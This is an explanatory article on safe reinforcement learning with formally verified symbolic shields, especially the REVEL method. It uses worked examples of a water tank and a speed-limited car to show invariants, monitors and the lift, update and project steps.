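# Safe reinforcement learning with verified symbolic policies and neural updates

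## What does it mean for an agent to be proved safe while it is still learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to do this without accidents, in some cases only after training and in others from the first trial. One family of methods switches back and forth between representing behaviour as a short program, which is simple enough for a computer to prove safe, and as a neural network, which improves more readily with practice. The central example is REVEL, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues introduced in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020).

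### Learning by trial and error

The learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent incurs a cost. (Many texts use a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed.) *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone. The drone's state is its position, its actions are the directions it can fly in, and it incurs a small cost for every step and a large one for a collision.

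A policy maps each state to an action or a distribution over actions. Learning is a search for the policy π with the lowest expected total cost, J(π) = E[Σ γⁱcᵢ], where cᵢ is the cost at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight.

The agent does not know at the start what its actions lead to, so it has to explore by trying some whose results it cannot foresee. Most current systems compute the policy with a neural network and train it by gradient steps, small changes to the network's weights that lower the estimated cost. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG) is a standard algorithm of this kind for continuous actions such as a steering angle or a motor force. It does not treat safety separately from cost. Designers can add a penalty for accidents, as Anderson and colleagues did when they used DDPG as a baseline, but the agent mostly learns about the penalty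 by having accidents.

Safe exploration requires the agent to avoid unsafe states during training as well as afterwards. A bad experiment during training hardly matters in a video game, but it can do harm in the physical world. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product on a factory floor, where a bad experiment can wreck the arm or injure someone nearby.

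### Limits on average harm

Many methods are not designed to meet that requirement. A common one adds a safety cost to the objective and raises its weight for as long as the agent exceeds a set limit. *Safe and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Greg Anderson, REVEL's first author, calls the result "safety at convergence", meaning that the agent stays within the limit once training has converged but may exceed it before then.

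Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, aims to respect the limit throughout. It works with a constrained Markov decision process, in which each policy has an expected safety cost J_C(π) that must stay below a limit d. CPO restricts how far a single update may move the policy. Achiam and colleagues proved that after each such update the expected safety cost is at most

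d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the permitted size of the update and ε is the largest change in long-run safety cost, over all states, that comes from letting the new policy pick one action. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400. The version that people actually run also approximates the update in the theorem. Work in this line continues: Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report that such methods often become unstable near the limit, and propose a penalty that starts to rise before the agent gets there.

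Even when perfectly enforced, a limit of this sort applies only to an average. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred complies (ignoring discounting). That is good enough for some applications, but for others Anderson and colleagues want a worst-case guarantee that no unsafe state can occur. Such a guarantee may not exist. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a drone cannot rule out a collision with aircraft that fly erratically, and that accepting a small risk is then the realistic choice.

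### The worst-case model and the invariant

A worst-case guarantee requires a description of everything the environment might do. Anderson and colleagues therefore describe the environment's dynamics in two ways. One is the usual probabilistic function P, which gives the chance of each next state. The other is the worst-case model P#, which maps a state s and action a to a set of next states, P#(s, a). This set must include every state that has positive probability under P, but it may also include states that cannot occur.

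*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 flow in while the valve is open. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. If the level is L and the valve is open, the level one second later lies in [L, L + 2]. If the valve is closed, the level lies in [L − 1, L]. These two intervals are P#.

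A symbolic policy is one written as a short program, such as "open the valve when the level is below 50, otherwise close it." For a policy π and a set of states S, let reach₁(π, S) be the union of P#(s, a) over all states s in S and all actions a that π might take in s. Applying the same operation again gives reach₂, then reach₃, and so on. The policy is safe if none of these sets contains an unsafe state when S is the set of possible start states.

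Nobody can check infinitely many sets one at a time, so the proof uses an invariant, a set of states φ that meets three conditions:

- φ contains every start state.
- φ is closed: from any state in φ, the policy leads only to states in φ, whatever P# allows.
- φ contains no unsafe state.

Suppose the tank starts with between 40 and 60 litres, and let φ = [40, 60]. If the level is below 50, the valve opens, and the next level is at least 40 and less than 52. If the level is 50 or above, the valve closes, and the next level is between 49 and 60. Both ranges are inside φ, and φ is far from 0 and 100, so checking a single step proves that the tank stays safe at every later step.

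REVEL's verifier finds invariants by abstract interpretation, a method that runs whole sets of states through the policy and the environment and always over-estimates which states are reachable. A typical set is a box, with a lower and upper bound for each state variable. If the boxes contain no unsafe state, no real trajectory can reach one. But the boxes can also contain unsafe states that no real trajectory reaches, and then the proof fails. For example, if the verifier runs [40, 60] through the tank policy without tracking which levels go with which valve setting, it gets [39, 62]. The interval keeps growing and reaches 100 after twenty seconds, which is a false alarm. Splitting the box at 50 prevents this, and the split is easy to choose because 50 appears in the program.

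Abstract interpretation is one way to do reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state a system can reach in a given number of steps. An analysis that stops after a fixed number of steps gives only a bounded-time guarantee: the system won't reach an unsafe state within those steps, but it might afterward. The safety properties in REVEL's benchmarks are bounded in this way.

### Monitors and static shields

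Besides certifying one policy, an invariant makes it possible to let an unproved policy act. At each step, a monitor checks whether P#(s, a) lies inside φ for the action that the learner proposes. If it does, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a shield, here the proved policy, supplies its own action, and closure guarantees that this action keeps the system in φ. The learner can be any policy, including a network with random weights at the start of training.

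Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning for systems with finitely many abstract states. They compute the shield before training, from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or correct the agent's choice afterwards. The computation looks ahead to what could follow each action. In the full version of their tank example, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 2 litres per second, three seconds of inflow would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, but starting from 94 or more would fill the tank to the brim.

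Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used theorem proving to reach a similar design. They prove a set of control choices safe for a physical model, such as a car that obeys given equations of motion, and derive from the proof a monitor that confines the learner to those choices. A second monitor compares each observed movement with the equations. When the two disagree, the proof no longer applies, and the algorithm lets the agent try unverified actions to try to return to conditions the model describes. The algorithm thus openly allows for a weakness that all these methods share, which is that a shield protects only against dangers its model contains.

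Both designs use a static shield, which is built before training and never changed. This is still normal practice. For example, Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library that computes the risk of every action in every state once, stores the results, and applies them through a wrapper around a standard training environment. The library handles only small state spaces because it lists the states one by one.

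This step-by-step checking suits worst-case safety but not probabilistic safety. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that when some risk of harm is acceptable, no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. In their counterexample, the agent lands in one of two places with equal probability, each place offers a fatal action, and the limit on the risk of death is one half. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the places is within the limit, while under a policy that takes it in both, the agent is certain to die. A shield's decision depends only on the place the agent has reached, so it cannot distinguish between the two policies.

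### What a fixed shield costs the learner

Static shields can forbid more than safety requires, partly because they guard against the worst case. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only when its model makes that necessary, but the model counts every possibility, however remote. Heck and colleagues note that such a shield may end up blocking most actions. In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone flew among buildings in gusty wind. The shield that tolerated no risk sent it on a long detour and gave it a lower final reward than shields that tolerated a risk of 3% or 5%. Shielding helped in another of their demonstrations, with a hostile second drone, where the shielded agent never had a collision and learned in a fraction of the time.

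The other reason matters more for REVEL, which deals with continuous states and actions, where designers can rarely compute the largest set of states from which safety is achievable. Instead, the designer has one proved policy and its invariant. In the tank, the invariant [40, 60] makes the monitor reject any action that might take the level below 40. Perhaps the heater uses least energy at 25 litres, which is safe, but the agent will never discover this because the monitor won't let it go there. A wider invariant is easy to spot with a single variable, but not with a dozen interacting ones, and the first safe policy that an engineer writes by hand is usually too conservative. Anderson and colleagues call this a "one-size-fits-all" strategy because the monitor stays the same whatever the agent learns.

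The obvious remedy is to let the shield change during training. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) does this with a probabilistic guarantee, by proposing a new safe set from the data collected so far and adopting it only if it passes a certification test. REVEL is designed to give a worst-case guarantee and to make the new shield resemble what the neural policy has learned.

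### Why not prove each new network safe?

A proof that a neural policy is safe applies only to the particular function that was verified. A gradient step changes the policy's weights, often thousands of them, and produces a different function with no proof. Verifying the neural policy directly, without a shield, would be the simplest approach, but keeping the policy proved safe during training would require a new proof after each of a great many steps.

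Each proof is also hard to get. The usual approach, described in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), computes the actions a network could take from a set of states, then the states those actions could lead to, and repeats. Each pass starts from the previous pass's over-estimate. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that these errors were often large in early tools. A network also has no line like the one containing 50 in the tank program to show where to split a box. In 2020, the best tools that Anderson and colleagues tried could not verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour.

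The tools have improved considerably since then. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that splits a region wherever its bounds are inconclusive and handles tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) goes further by using reachability analysis during training, on systems with up to 72 dimensions. It adds a penalty for large reachable sets, which steers the network towards behaviour that is easier to certify. However, the penalty does not prove that each intermediate network was safe to run, and the networks learn from recorded trajectories. Shen and Chou say the typical practice is still to check a network after training, with resource-intensive rounds of retraining when the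 check fails.

REVEL starts from a symbolic policy already proved safe and repeats three steps, none of which requires a proof about the neural network. *Lift* copies the symbolic policy into a neural one. *Update* trains the neural policy by gradients, while the symbolic policy serves as its shield. *Project* maps the improved neural policy back to a new symbolic policy with a new proof, and that policy becomes the next shield.

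## How can a neural policy be trained without losing the proof?

REVEL keeps its proof during training by attaching it to the symbolic policy, which stays the same while the network changes. The agent acts through a neurosymbolic policy h, which combines a neural policy f, a symbolic policy g, and an invariant φ that proves g safe:

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

The monitor checks whether every state that could follow the network's action lies in φ. If so, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the symbolic policy's action.

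This switch is older than REVEL. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to networks that had already finished training. They searched for a short program that imitates the network, proved the program safe, and ran the two together. The proof covers only the program, and the network can behave differently, so the switch is needed to keep the pair safe. In one test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 23 degrees of upright. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone reached an unsafe state 60 times. With the switch it never did, and the program intervened only 65 times.

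The program alone would also have been safe, but it performed worse. On a self-driving benchmark, it took an average of 514 steps to settle into steady driving, compared with 146 for the shielded network. Zhu and colleagues trained their networks without the shield, which is fine in a simulator. Anderson and colleagues, who built REVEL on the same code, applied the switch between network and program during training.

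### A car with a speed limit

A car with a single state variable, its speed v, is enough to show how this works. The action a is an acceleration, and in one time step the speed changes to

v' = v + 0.1a + ε,

where ε is an unknown disturbance between −0.01 and 0.01, such as a gust of wind. The car starts at rest, and any speed above 1 is unsafe. The worst-case model P#(v, a) is therefore the interval from v + 0.1a − 0.01 to v + 0.1a + 0.01.

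Let the symbolic policy be g(v) = 4 − 5v, which accelerates when the car is slow and brakes when it is fast, and let φ = [0, 1]. Putting g into the equation gives v' = 0.5v + 0.4 + ε. If v is in φ, the next speed is between 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39 and 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, so it is also in φ. Since φ also contains the starting speed and no speed above 1, it is an invariant, and g is safe.

Suppose the car is travelling at 0.9 and the network proposes a = 1. The next speed would be between 0.99 and 1.01. Part of that interval is outside φ, so the monitor rejects the proposal, although the car would break the limit only if the disturbance were positive. The agent takes g(0.9) = −0.5 instead, and the speed drops to between 0.84 and 0.86. If the network had proposed a = 0.8, the next speed would have been between 0.97 and 0.99, and the monitor would have accepted the proposal.

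The correction from 1 to −0.5 is larger than necessary, because 0.9 would also have been acceptable. Some other systems look for the smallest change that makes an action safe. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes a safety filter for drones (another name for a shield with its monitor) that finds this change by solving an optimisation problem at every step. REVEL doesn't need this search because it already has a proof that g's action is safe, but the car loses speed. If the network proposes a = 1 at every step, the speed bounces between about 0.85 and 0.99 even without any disturbance, which control engineers call chattering. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated platoon of eight cars. The network alone failed 40 times in 1,000 runs, but the program had to correct it 1,080 times, because the network kept proposing another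 unsafe action straight after a correction.

The monitor has to check that the next state is in φ, not just that it is safe. A fast car one metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it may be too late to brake. A monitor that only checked for crashes one step ahead would let the car get into that position. From any state in φ, the car can always stay safe by following g. Under the definition in Anderson's doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (2023), the monitor may approve an action only if following the shield from then on would be safe. The monitor does reject some actions needlessly. At a speed of 0.05, the action a = −1 would make the car roll slowly backwards, which breaks no rule of the example, but the monitor rejects it because φ contains no negative speeds.

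### Why the network cannot break the proof

In the paper by Anderson and colleagues, φ is closed under the policy g, but the network f on its own might leave φ at the first step. The proof must show that φ is also an invariant of the combined policy h, whatever function f is.

The proof is by induction over time steps. The first state is in φ, because φ contains every start state. Now suppose that the state s at some later step is in φ. There are two cases:

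- If P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, the agent takes the network's action. The next state belongs to P#(s, f(s)), so it is in φ.
- Otherwise the agent takes g(s). The next state belongs to P#(s, g(s)), which is inside φ because φ is closed under g.

Either way the next state is in φ, and so is every state after it. Since φ contains no unsafe state, the agent never reaches one.

This argument assumes nothing about f. Each step of the induction concerns a single action, so the network may even be a different function at each step, and the proof still holds when training changes it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version: with a suitable filter, any sequence of policies from any learning algorithm stays in the safe set. The paper assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could lead outside the largest possible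 invariant. REVEL's φ is usually smaller than this invariant, but the safety part of the argument doesn't depend on the size of φ.

The argument depends on three other conditions. P# must cover everything the environment can do. The monitor must check the action that the agent actually takes, so if the training algorithm explores by adding random noise to the network's output, as DDPG does, the noise must be added before the check. Every episode (one run of the task, after which the environment resets) must start inside φ.

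The last condition is easy to overlook, because a state can satisfy all the constraints and still have no safe continuation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore tested each start state with their filter and drew another if it failed. With filtered actions, safe starts and a penalty for corrections, their simulated drone broke its constraints in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 83% for a drone trained without any of these. The remaining violations occurred because they deliberately let the filter relax the constraints slightly so that it could always return an action.

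### Lift

The lift step gives the network its starting behaviour. In the theory, f is g in neural form. In practice, REVEL trains a new network with random initial weights to imitate g, using examples of states paired with the actions g takes in them. For the car, these might be an acceleration of 3 at speed 0.2, 1.5 at speed 0.5, and −0.5 at speed 0.9. Rohin Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that imitating g only requires running g, which is already known to be safe.

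The copy is unlikely to be exact. Another reviewer of Anderson and colleagues worried that the lift step might lose the original shield's proven safety, since nothing guarantees that the network reproduces the shield. The lifted policy remains safe because it is h, which contains the original g and φ as well as the network. If the copy outputs 1.2 at speed 0.9, where g would output −0.5, the monitor rejects it and the car brakes as before. The reviewer considered the matter fully resolved after the authors replied and the reviewers discussed it. Anderson also notes in his thesis that the lifted policy is safe even if the imitation does not converge. A poor copy mostly reduces performance, since the shield has to step in more often and gradient training starts from a worse policy.

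### Update

The update step trains the network by gradients and leaves the rest alone. If the triple (g, φ, f) stands for the combined policy, one gradient step turns it into

(g, φ, f − η∇J),

where J is the expected cost, η is the step size, and the gradient is taken only with respect to the neural part. The next step can follow immediately, because the induction proof applies to the new triple exactly as it did to the old one.

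Suppose the car's cost falls as its speed rises. Under g, the speed settles near 0.8, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8. The lifted network starts at about that speed, and training can then raise it. The fastest policy that the monitor never corrects is a = 9.9 − 10v, which brings the speed to 0.99, give or take the disturbance. This is almost a quarter faster than under g and requires no new proof.

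In this example, φ already contains every permitted forward speed. In harder problems, φ leaves out many safe states, and the update step can't add them. To include them, REVEL needs a new symbolic policy with a new invariant, which the project step constructs.

The agent collects data by running h, but REVEL computes the gradient as though f had chosen every action, which introduces a bias whenever the shield has overridden the network. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe two ways to record a corrected step. The first is to store the action the network proposed together with what happened next. For the car at speed 0.9, the network would then learn that a = 1 leads to a speed of about 0.85. This is true only of the car with its shield, so the shield in effect becomes part of the environment. The second is to store the shield's action, −0.5, as if an expert had demonstrated it. This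 works only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose.

A designer can also penalize the network each time the filter corrects its action. In the drone experiments, the penalty grew with the square of the difference between the proposed action and the one carried out. This trains the network to avoid proposing actions that the filter would change, without needing an accident first.

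### The schedule of checks

REVEL does very different amounts of checking for the three parts of the method:

| Part | What REVEL checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action f(s) | Whether P#(s, f(s)) lies inside φ | At every step in the environment |
| Symbolic policy g | Whether φ proves it safe | Once at the start, and again whenever a new g replaces the old one |
| Network f | Nothing | Never |

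Most of the experiments by Anderson and colleagues ran for 100,000 steps, during which REVEL introduced five new shields at even intervals. So the monitor made about 100,000 checks, while the symbolic policy changed only five times. Finding and proving each new shield takes many calls to the verifier. Each check is also smaller than a proof about g, because it covers one state and one action, while the proof has to cover every state in φ at once. For the car, a check means computing two numbers and comparing them with 0 and 1.

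Changing the shield between episodes is safe because the agent returns to a start state, and every invariant contains all the start states. During an episode, the new invariant may exclude the agent's current state even though the old one contained it, in which case the new proof would not cover what happened next.

### A guarantee for a limited time

The proof for the car has no time limit, because g never leaves φ. The experiments had only bounded-time guarantees. Anderson states that, for a fixed T, the combined policy cannot reach an unsafe state within T steps of any state in φ. This is easier to prove, because the verifier doesn't have to find a set that the policy stays in forever.

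The difference appears if we replace the car's shield with one that always chooses a = 0 and let φ = [0, 0.5]. The disturbance can now add 0.01 to the speed at every step. A car travelling at 0.5 may be at 0.51 one step later, so φ is not closed. But after 50 steps the speed is at most 1, which is still allowed. The shield is therefore guaranteed safe for T = 50, but it could fail at step 51.

Without closure, the second case of the induction fails because g's action may lead out of φ, so safety needs a different argument. For any step t up to T, there is a most recent step at which the state was in φ, because the first state was in φ. The monitor cannot have accepted a network action since then, because an accepted action always leads into φ. So g has chosen every action since that step, for at most T steps, and the proof about g covers this case. The state at step t is therefore safe.

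Each accepted action renews the shield's guarantee for another T steps. If the car's speed has risen to 0.6 and the network proposes a = −2, the next speed is about 0.4, so the monitor accepts the action and the shield is guaranteed safe for another 50 steps. The guarantee ends only when the shield has acted more than T times in a row.

A time limit on the guarantee may not matter during training, because a guarantee at least as long as the episode covers everything the agent does. Episodes in the experiments lasted at most 100 steps, or 200 in four of the ten benchmarks. The limit does matter for a machine that has to run for hours without a reset. Zhu and colleagues used the switch with invariants that hold for unlimited time, on systems with up to 18 state variables, so the switch is not what causes the limit. They described each invariant by a polynomial that is positive on all unsafe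 states and can never become positive along a run that starts safely.

### After training

REVEL returns the combined policy h, so the monitor, the worst-case model and the shield have to run wherever the agent is used. Without them, the network would have no proof of safety, and it might also perform badly because it learned to act with the shield's help.

In one of the simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a drone had to follow a figure-eight path, and the highest possible return (total reward) was 250. A policy trained with the filter scored 214 with the filter on and 31 with it off. When they made the penalty for corrections ten times larger, the policy scored 211 either way. But without the filter, every policy they tested broke the constraints, including this one, so its high return didn't show that it was safe. A policy trained without the filter dropped from 222 to 200 when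 the filter was switched on.

The theorem of Oh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It guarantees performance close to that of the best safe policy only if the trained policy runs behind the same filter used in training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to play a touchdown game, also uses one filter throughout and describes this as critical, because the policy learns tactics that the filter won't interrupt. That filter relies on a learned estimate of safety, so it lacks the kind of proof that REVEL has.

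A gentler option is to withdraw the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tests this on six small navigation and pursuit tasks in which the agent cannot see the full state. Over 5,000 episodes, agents that never had a shield committed an average of 1,023 violations after learning. Agents that lost their shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes of training committed 502. When the shield acted with a probability that fell gradually to zero, agents committed 5 violations after learning and 27 during it. Agents that kept the shield committed none at any stage. Fading the shield out leaves a simpler system to run and may be good enough where violations are tolerable, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee.

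## How is the trained policy turned back into a proved symbolic one?

The project step looks for the symbolic policy that behaves most like the trained policy, among those that the verifier can prove safe. If h is the combined policy after training and G is the class of symbolic policies that the designer allows, the new shield is

g′ = argmin D(g″, h), over all g″ in G that have a proof of safety,

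where D measures how much two policies differ. A common choice is the average squared difference between their actions, so a state in which h accelerates at 2 and the candidate at 1.5 contributes 0.25.

REVEL takes the idea of projecting by imitation from PROPEL, the method it builds on. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) used it in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* to find short programs for driving a simulated racing car. One two-line program controls the accelerator using only two of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for a higher engine speed when the car is close to the middle of the track and a lower one otherwise.

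PROPEL has no safety requirement, so it can keep whichever program imitates the network best. REVEL can't, because a very good imitation may be unsafe. For example, the car in the previous section has a speed limit of 1, and its speed changes to v' = v + 0.1a + ε, with ε between −0.01 and 0.01. If the network has learned the fastest safe policy, a = 9.9 − 10v, then the program a = 10.1 − 10v differs from it by only 0.2 at every speed but takes the car to about 1.01, over the limit. The original shield, a = 4 − 5v, is a much worse imitation, but it is safe. *VESPA* (2026), which verifies decision-tree policies, found in its evaluation that a tree's average return does not indicate whether it is safe either.

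Zhu and colleagues extracted programs from trained networks by searching for a program and then verifying it. The search tried random changes to the program's parameters and moved toward those that brought its actions closer to the network's, with a large penalty for any unsafe state in the simulated runs. If the proof failed, they halved the radius of the set of start states and tried again, until a collection of programs together covered every start state. REVEL runs the verifier during the search, so the candidate is a proved policy after every step.

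### Piecewise linear policies

Anderson and colleagues chose piecewise linear policies for G. Such a policy divides the state space into regions and uses a separate linear rule in each:

g(s) = g₁(s) if χ₁(s) holds; g₂(s) if χ₂(s) holds and χ₁(s) does not; and so on.

Each gᵢ is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Each χᵢ is a linear inequality, so the borders between regions are straight. For the car, "if v ≤ 0.5 then a = 4.9, otherwise a = 9.9 − 10v" is a policy with two regions.

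This class suits a verifier because linear formulas are easy to bound. Over a box of states, a linear function reaches its maximum and minimum at the corners, so a few multiplications give its exact range. The environment models in REVEL's experiments are also piecewise linear. Where the true dynamics contained a sine or cosine, Anderson replaced it with straight lines above and below the curve, and the worst-case model P# allows any value between them. Substituting a linear policy into a linear piece of the model gives another linear formula in the state variables.

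The borders also help the verifier choose where to split a box, as the 50 in the tank program did. Many neural networks are piecewise linear too, but they can have an enormous number of pieces. The decision trees in *VESPA* have even simpler borders. Each border compares a single variable with a threshold, so every region is a box, and the verifier uses this when it computes the reachable states.

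### Cutting a region and refitting it

REVEL builds the new shield by refining the old one. It repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Choose one region of the shield, using a heuristic.
2. Cut the region in two with a randomly sampled plane.
3. On each side of the cut, fit a linear policy that imitates the network and that the verifier can prove safe.
4. Compare the refined shield with the best one found so far, and keep it if it is closer to the trained policy.

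At the end, REVEL computes an invariant for the best shield and returns both. This invariant may differ from the old one. For example, a shield that brakes harder can recover from states in which a gentler one would crash, so its invariant can include those states, and the monitor will then let the network enter them.

The procedure always returns a safe shield, because the search starts with the old shield and replaces it only if it finds a better one. The fitting in step 3 also has a safe starting point. It starts with the linear rule that already applied to the whole region, and a rule that is safe throughout a region is safe in each part of it. If the search finds no better shield, the agent keeps the old one and the computing time is wasted.

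The new shield's imitation target is less clear than the formula suggests. In the pseudocode in Anderson's thesis, each linear piece imitates the network f alone, while the comparison in step 4 uses the combined policy h. f and h differ only in states where the monitor overrides the network. In those states, the network may propose an action that no safe policy could copy, in which case the fitting procedure has to stop before matching it.

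### A box of safe parameters

Step 3 fits the symbolic policy by ordinary gradient descent, with a proof at every iteration. REVEL first finds a box of parameter values in which every policy is provably safe. It then takes one gradient step to reduce the difference between the symbolic policy and the network on states gathered with DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm. If the step lands outside the box, REVEL moves the parameters to the nearest point inside. Then it computes a new box around the new parameters and repeats.

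For the car, a linear policy has the form a = θ₁v + θ₂, and the current shield has θ₁ = −5 and θ₂ = 4. The invariant stays at φ = [0, 1] throughout. Consider all the policies with θ₁ in [−5.5, −4.5] and θ₂ in [3.5, 4.5]. Substituting the policy into the equation for the car and collecting the terms in v gives

v' = (1 + 0.1θ₁)v + 0.1θ₂ + ε.

The factor in front of v lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so for v in [0, 1] the first term is between 0 and 0.55. The second term is between 0.35 and 0.45, and the disturbance adds or subtracts up to 0.01. The next speed therefore lies in [0.34, 1.01], which extends slightly past the limit. The box contains at least one unsafe policy, a = 4.5 − 4.5v, which can take a car from speed 1 to 1.01.

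REVEL searches the box for an unsafe policy, cuts off a part of the box that contains it, and repeats this until abstract interpretation can verify everything that remains. In this example, lowering the upper limit on θ₂ from 4.5 to 4.4 is enough. The next speed then lies in [0.34, 1.00], which is inside φ, so this single calculation proves that every policy in the remaining box is safe.

Now suppose the gradient step moves the parameters from (−5, 4) to (−4.4, 4.45). This policy is unsafe, since it could take the car from speed 1 to 1.015. Both values are above the limits of the trimmed box, so REVEL lowers each to its limit and gets (−4.5, 4.4). The new policy is a = 4.4 − 4.5v. It is already proved safe because it was in the box, and under it the car's speed settles at about 0.98 instead of 0.8. (Anderson's procedure starts with a box large enough to hold any possible gradient step before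 trimming. The box in this example is a little smaller to keep the numbers simple.)

The proof depends on how the verifier writes the formula. Suppose it had left the formula as v + 0.1(θ₁v + θ₂) + ε and put in an interval for each symbol. The first v contributes [0, 1], the term 0.1θ₁v [−0.55, 0], the term 0.1θ₂ [0.35, 0.44] and the disturbance [−0.01, 0.01]. These add up to [−0.21, 1.45], which is too wide to prove the same box of policies safe. The interval is too wide because v appears twice and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated. The upper bound of 1.45 combines a car at speed 1 with the braking of a car at speed 0. Collecting the terms in v removes this error for a linear policy, but there is no such simple rearrangement for a network with several nonlinear layers.

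### Why prove a small box at a time?

We can work out every safe linear policy for this car by hand. A linear formula is safe on all of [0, 1] if it is safe at the two ends. At v = 0, θ₂ must lie between 0.1 and 9.9, and at v = 1, θ₁ + θ₂ must lie between −9.9 and −0.1. The safe policies form a parallelogram in the plane of θ₁ and θ₂.

With more state variables, many steps of dynamics and a model made of many pieces, the set of safe parameters can have a complicated shape, and Anderson calls computing all of it in advance intractable. A small box of parameters is much easier to verify. Its policies choose similar actions, so the verifier's over-estimates stay small enough for the proof to succeed. With a wide box, the verifier has to bound very different policies all at once, and some of them are probably unsafe.

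REVEL does not need the whole set either. Gradient descent follows a path through parameter space and the box moves with it, so the verifier only has to prove that a "thin tube" of policies around the path is safe. If the network had learned to drive slowly, at a = 2 − 5v, the program could reach that policy through a series of overlapping boxes, even though the first box contains nothing close to it. Whenever the verified box is at least as large as the next gradient step, the safety requirement does not restrict that step.

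*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to find the largest safe region. Its goal is to guarantee that later training, on data nobody has seen yet, won't spoil what a model can already do, so it has to prove a region once and keep every future update inside it. Finding the largest such region exactly is intractable, so the paper restricts the search to boxes and zonotopes, which are like boxes but with slanted sides. It also points out that the largest region may be the wrong one, since it could be wide only in directions that don't help with the new task. REVEL partly avoids this problem because it computes each box for the step it is about to take.

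The slanted sides would help with the car. After the step above, the parameters are at (−4.5, 4.4), on the parallelogram's sloping edge, where θ₁ + θ₂ = −0.1. Any safe box containing this point must have it as its upper corner, since raising either parameter alone breaks the limit. But the program still accelerates less than the network at every speed below 1, so the next imitation step raises both parameters, and projecting onto the box returns them to the same point. The network's own policy, with parameters (−10, 9.9), is linear and safe, so an exact projection would return it. Reaching it requires moving along the edge, raising θ₂ while lowering θ₁, which upright boxes around the current point don't allow. The error is small in this case. The car settles at 0.98 instead of 0.99, though it takes longer to pick up speed.

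Parameter boxes also work for neural policies, within limits. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes a safe box around the weights of a trained network and clips the weights back into it after every gradient step on a new task. In one test, Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a small grid to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. After ordinary retraining on a second map, the agent stayed safe in only 10% of episodes on the first map. With clipping, it stayed safe in all of them without needing a monitor or shield. Both versions always reached the goal on the second map.

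Their proof is easier than REVEL's, however, because it checks the network's preferred action in a finite list of states, using labels that mark which actions could lead directly to an unsafe state. The proof for the car has to cover infinitely many speeds and follow the consequences of an action. Anisimov and colleagues use interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs, and the bounds get looser as the network gets deeper, which shrinks the box they can certify. They also can't guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task. REVEL has the same weakness within a single step, but it can move the box.

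### What a cut adds

So far the car has had one linear rule for all speeds. Now suppose its engine limits acceleration to 4.9. The network learns to use full power up to a speed of 0.5 and then to reduce acceleration according to a = 9.9 − 10v.

No single linear rule can do this safely. At speed 1 the car must brake slightly, with a at most −0.1, to allow for the disturbance. A line that starts at 4.9 and falls to −0.1 gives 2.4 at the halfway point, where the network still outputs 4.9. The constant rule a = 4.9 is much worse, because it would take a car at speed 1 to about 1.5.

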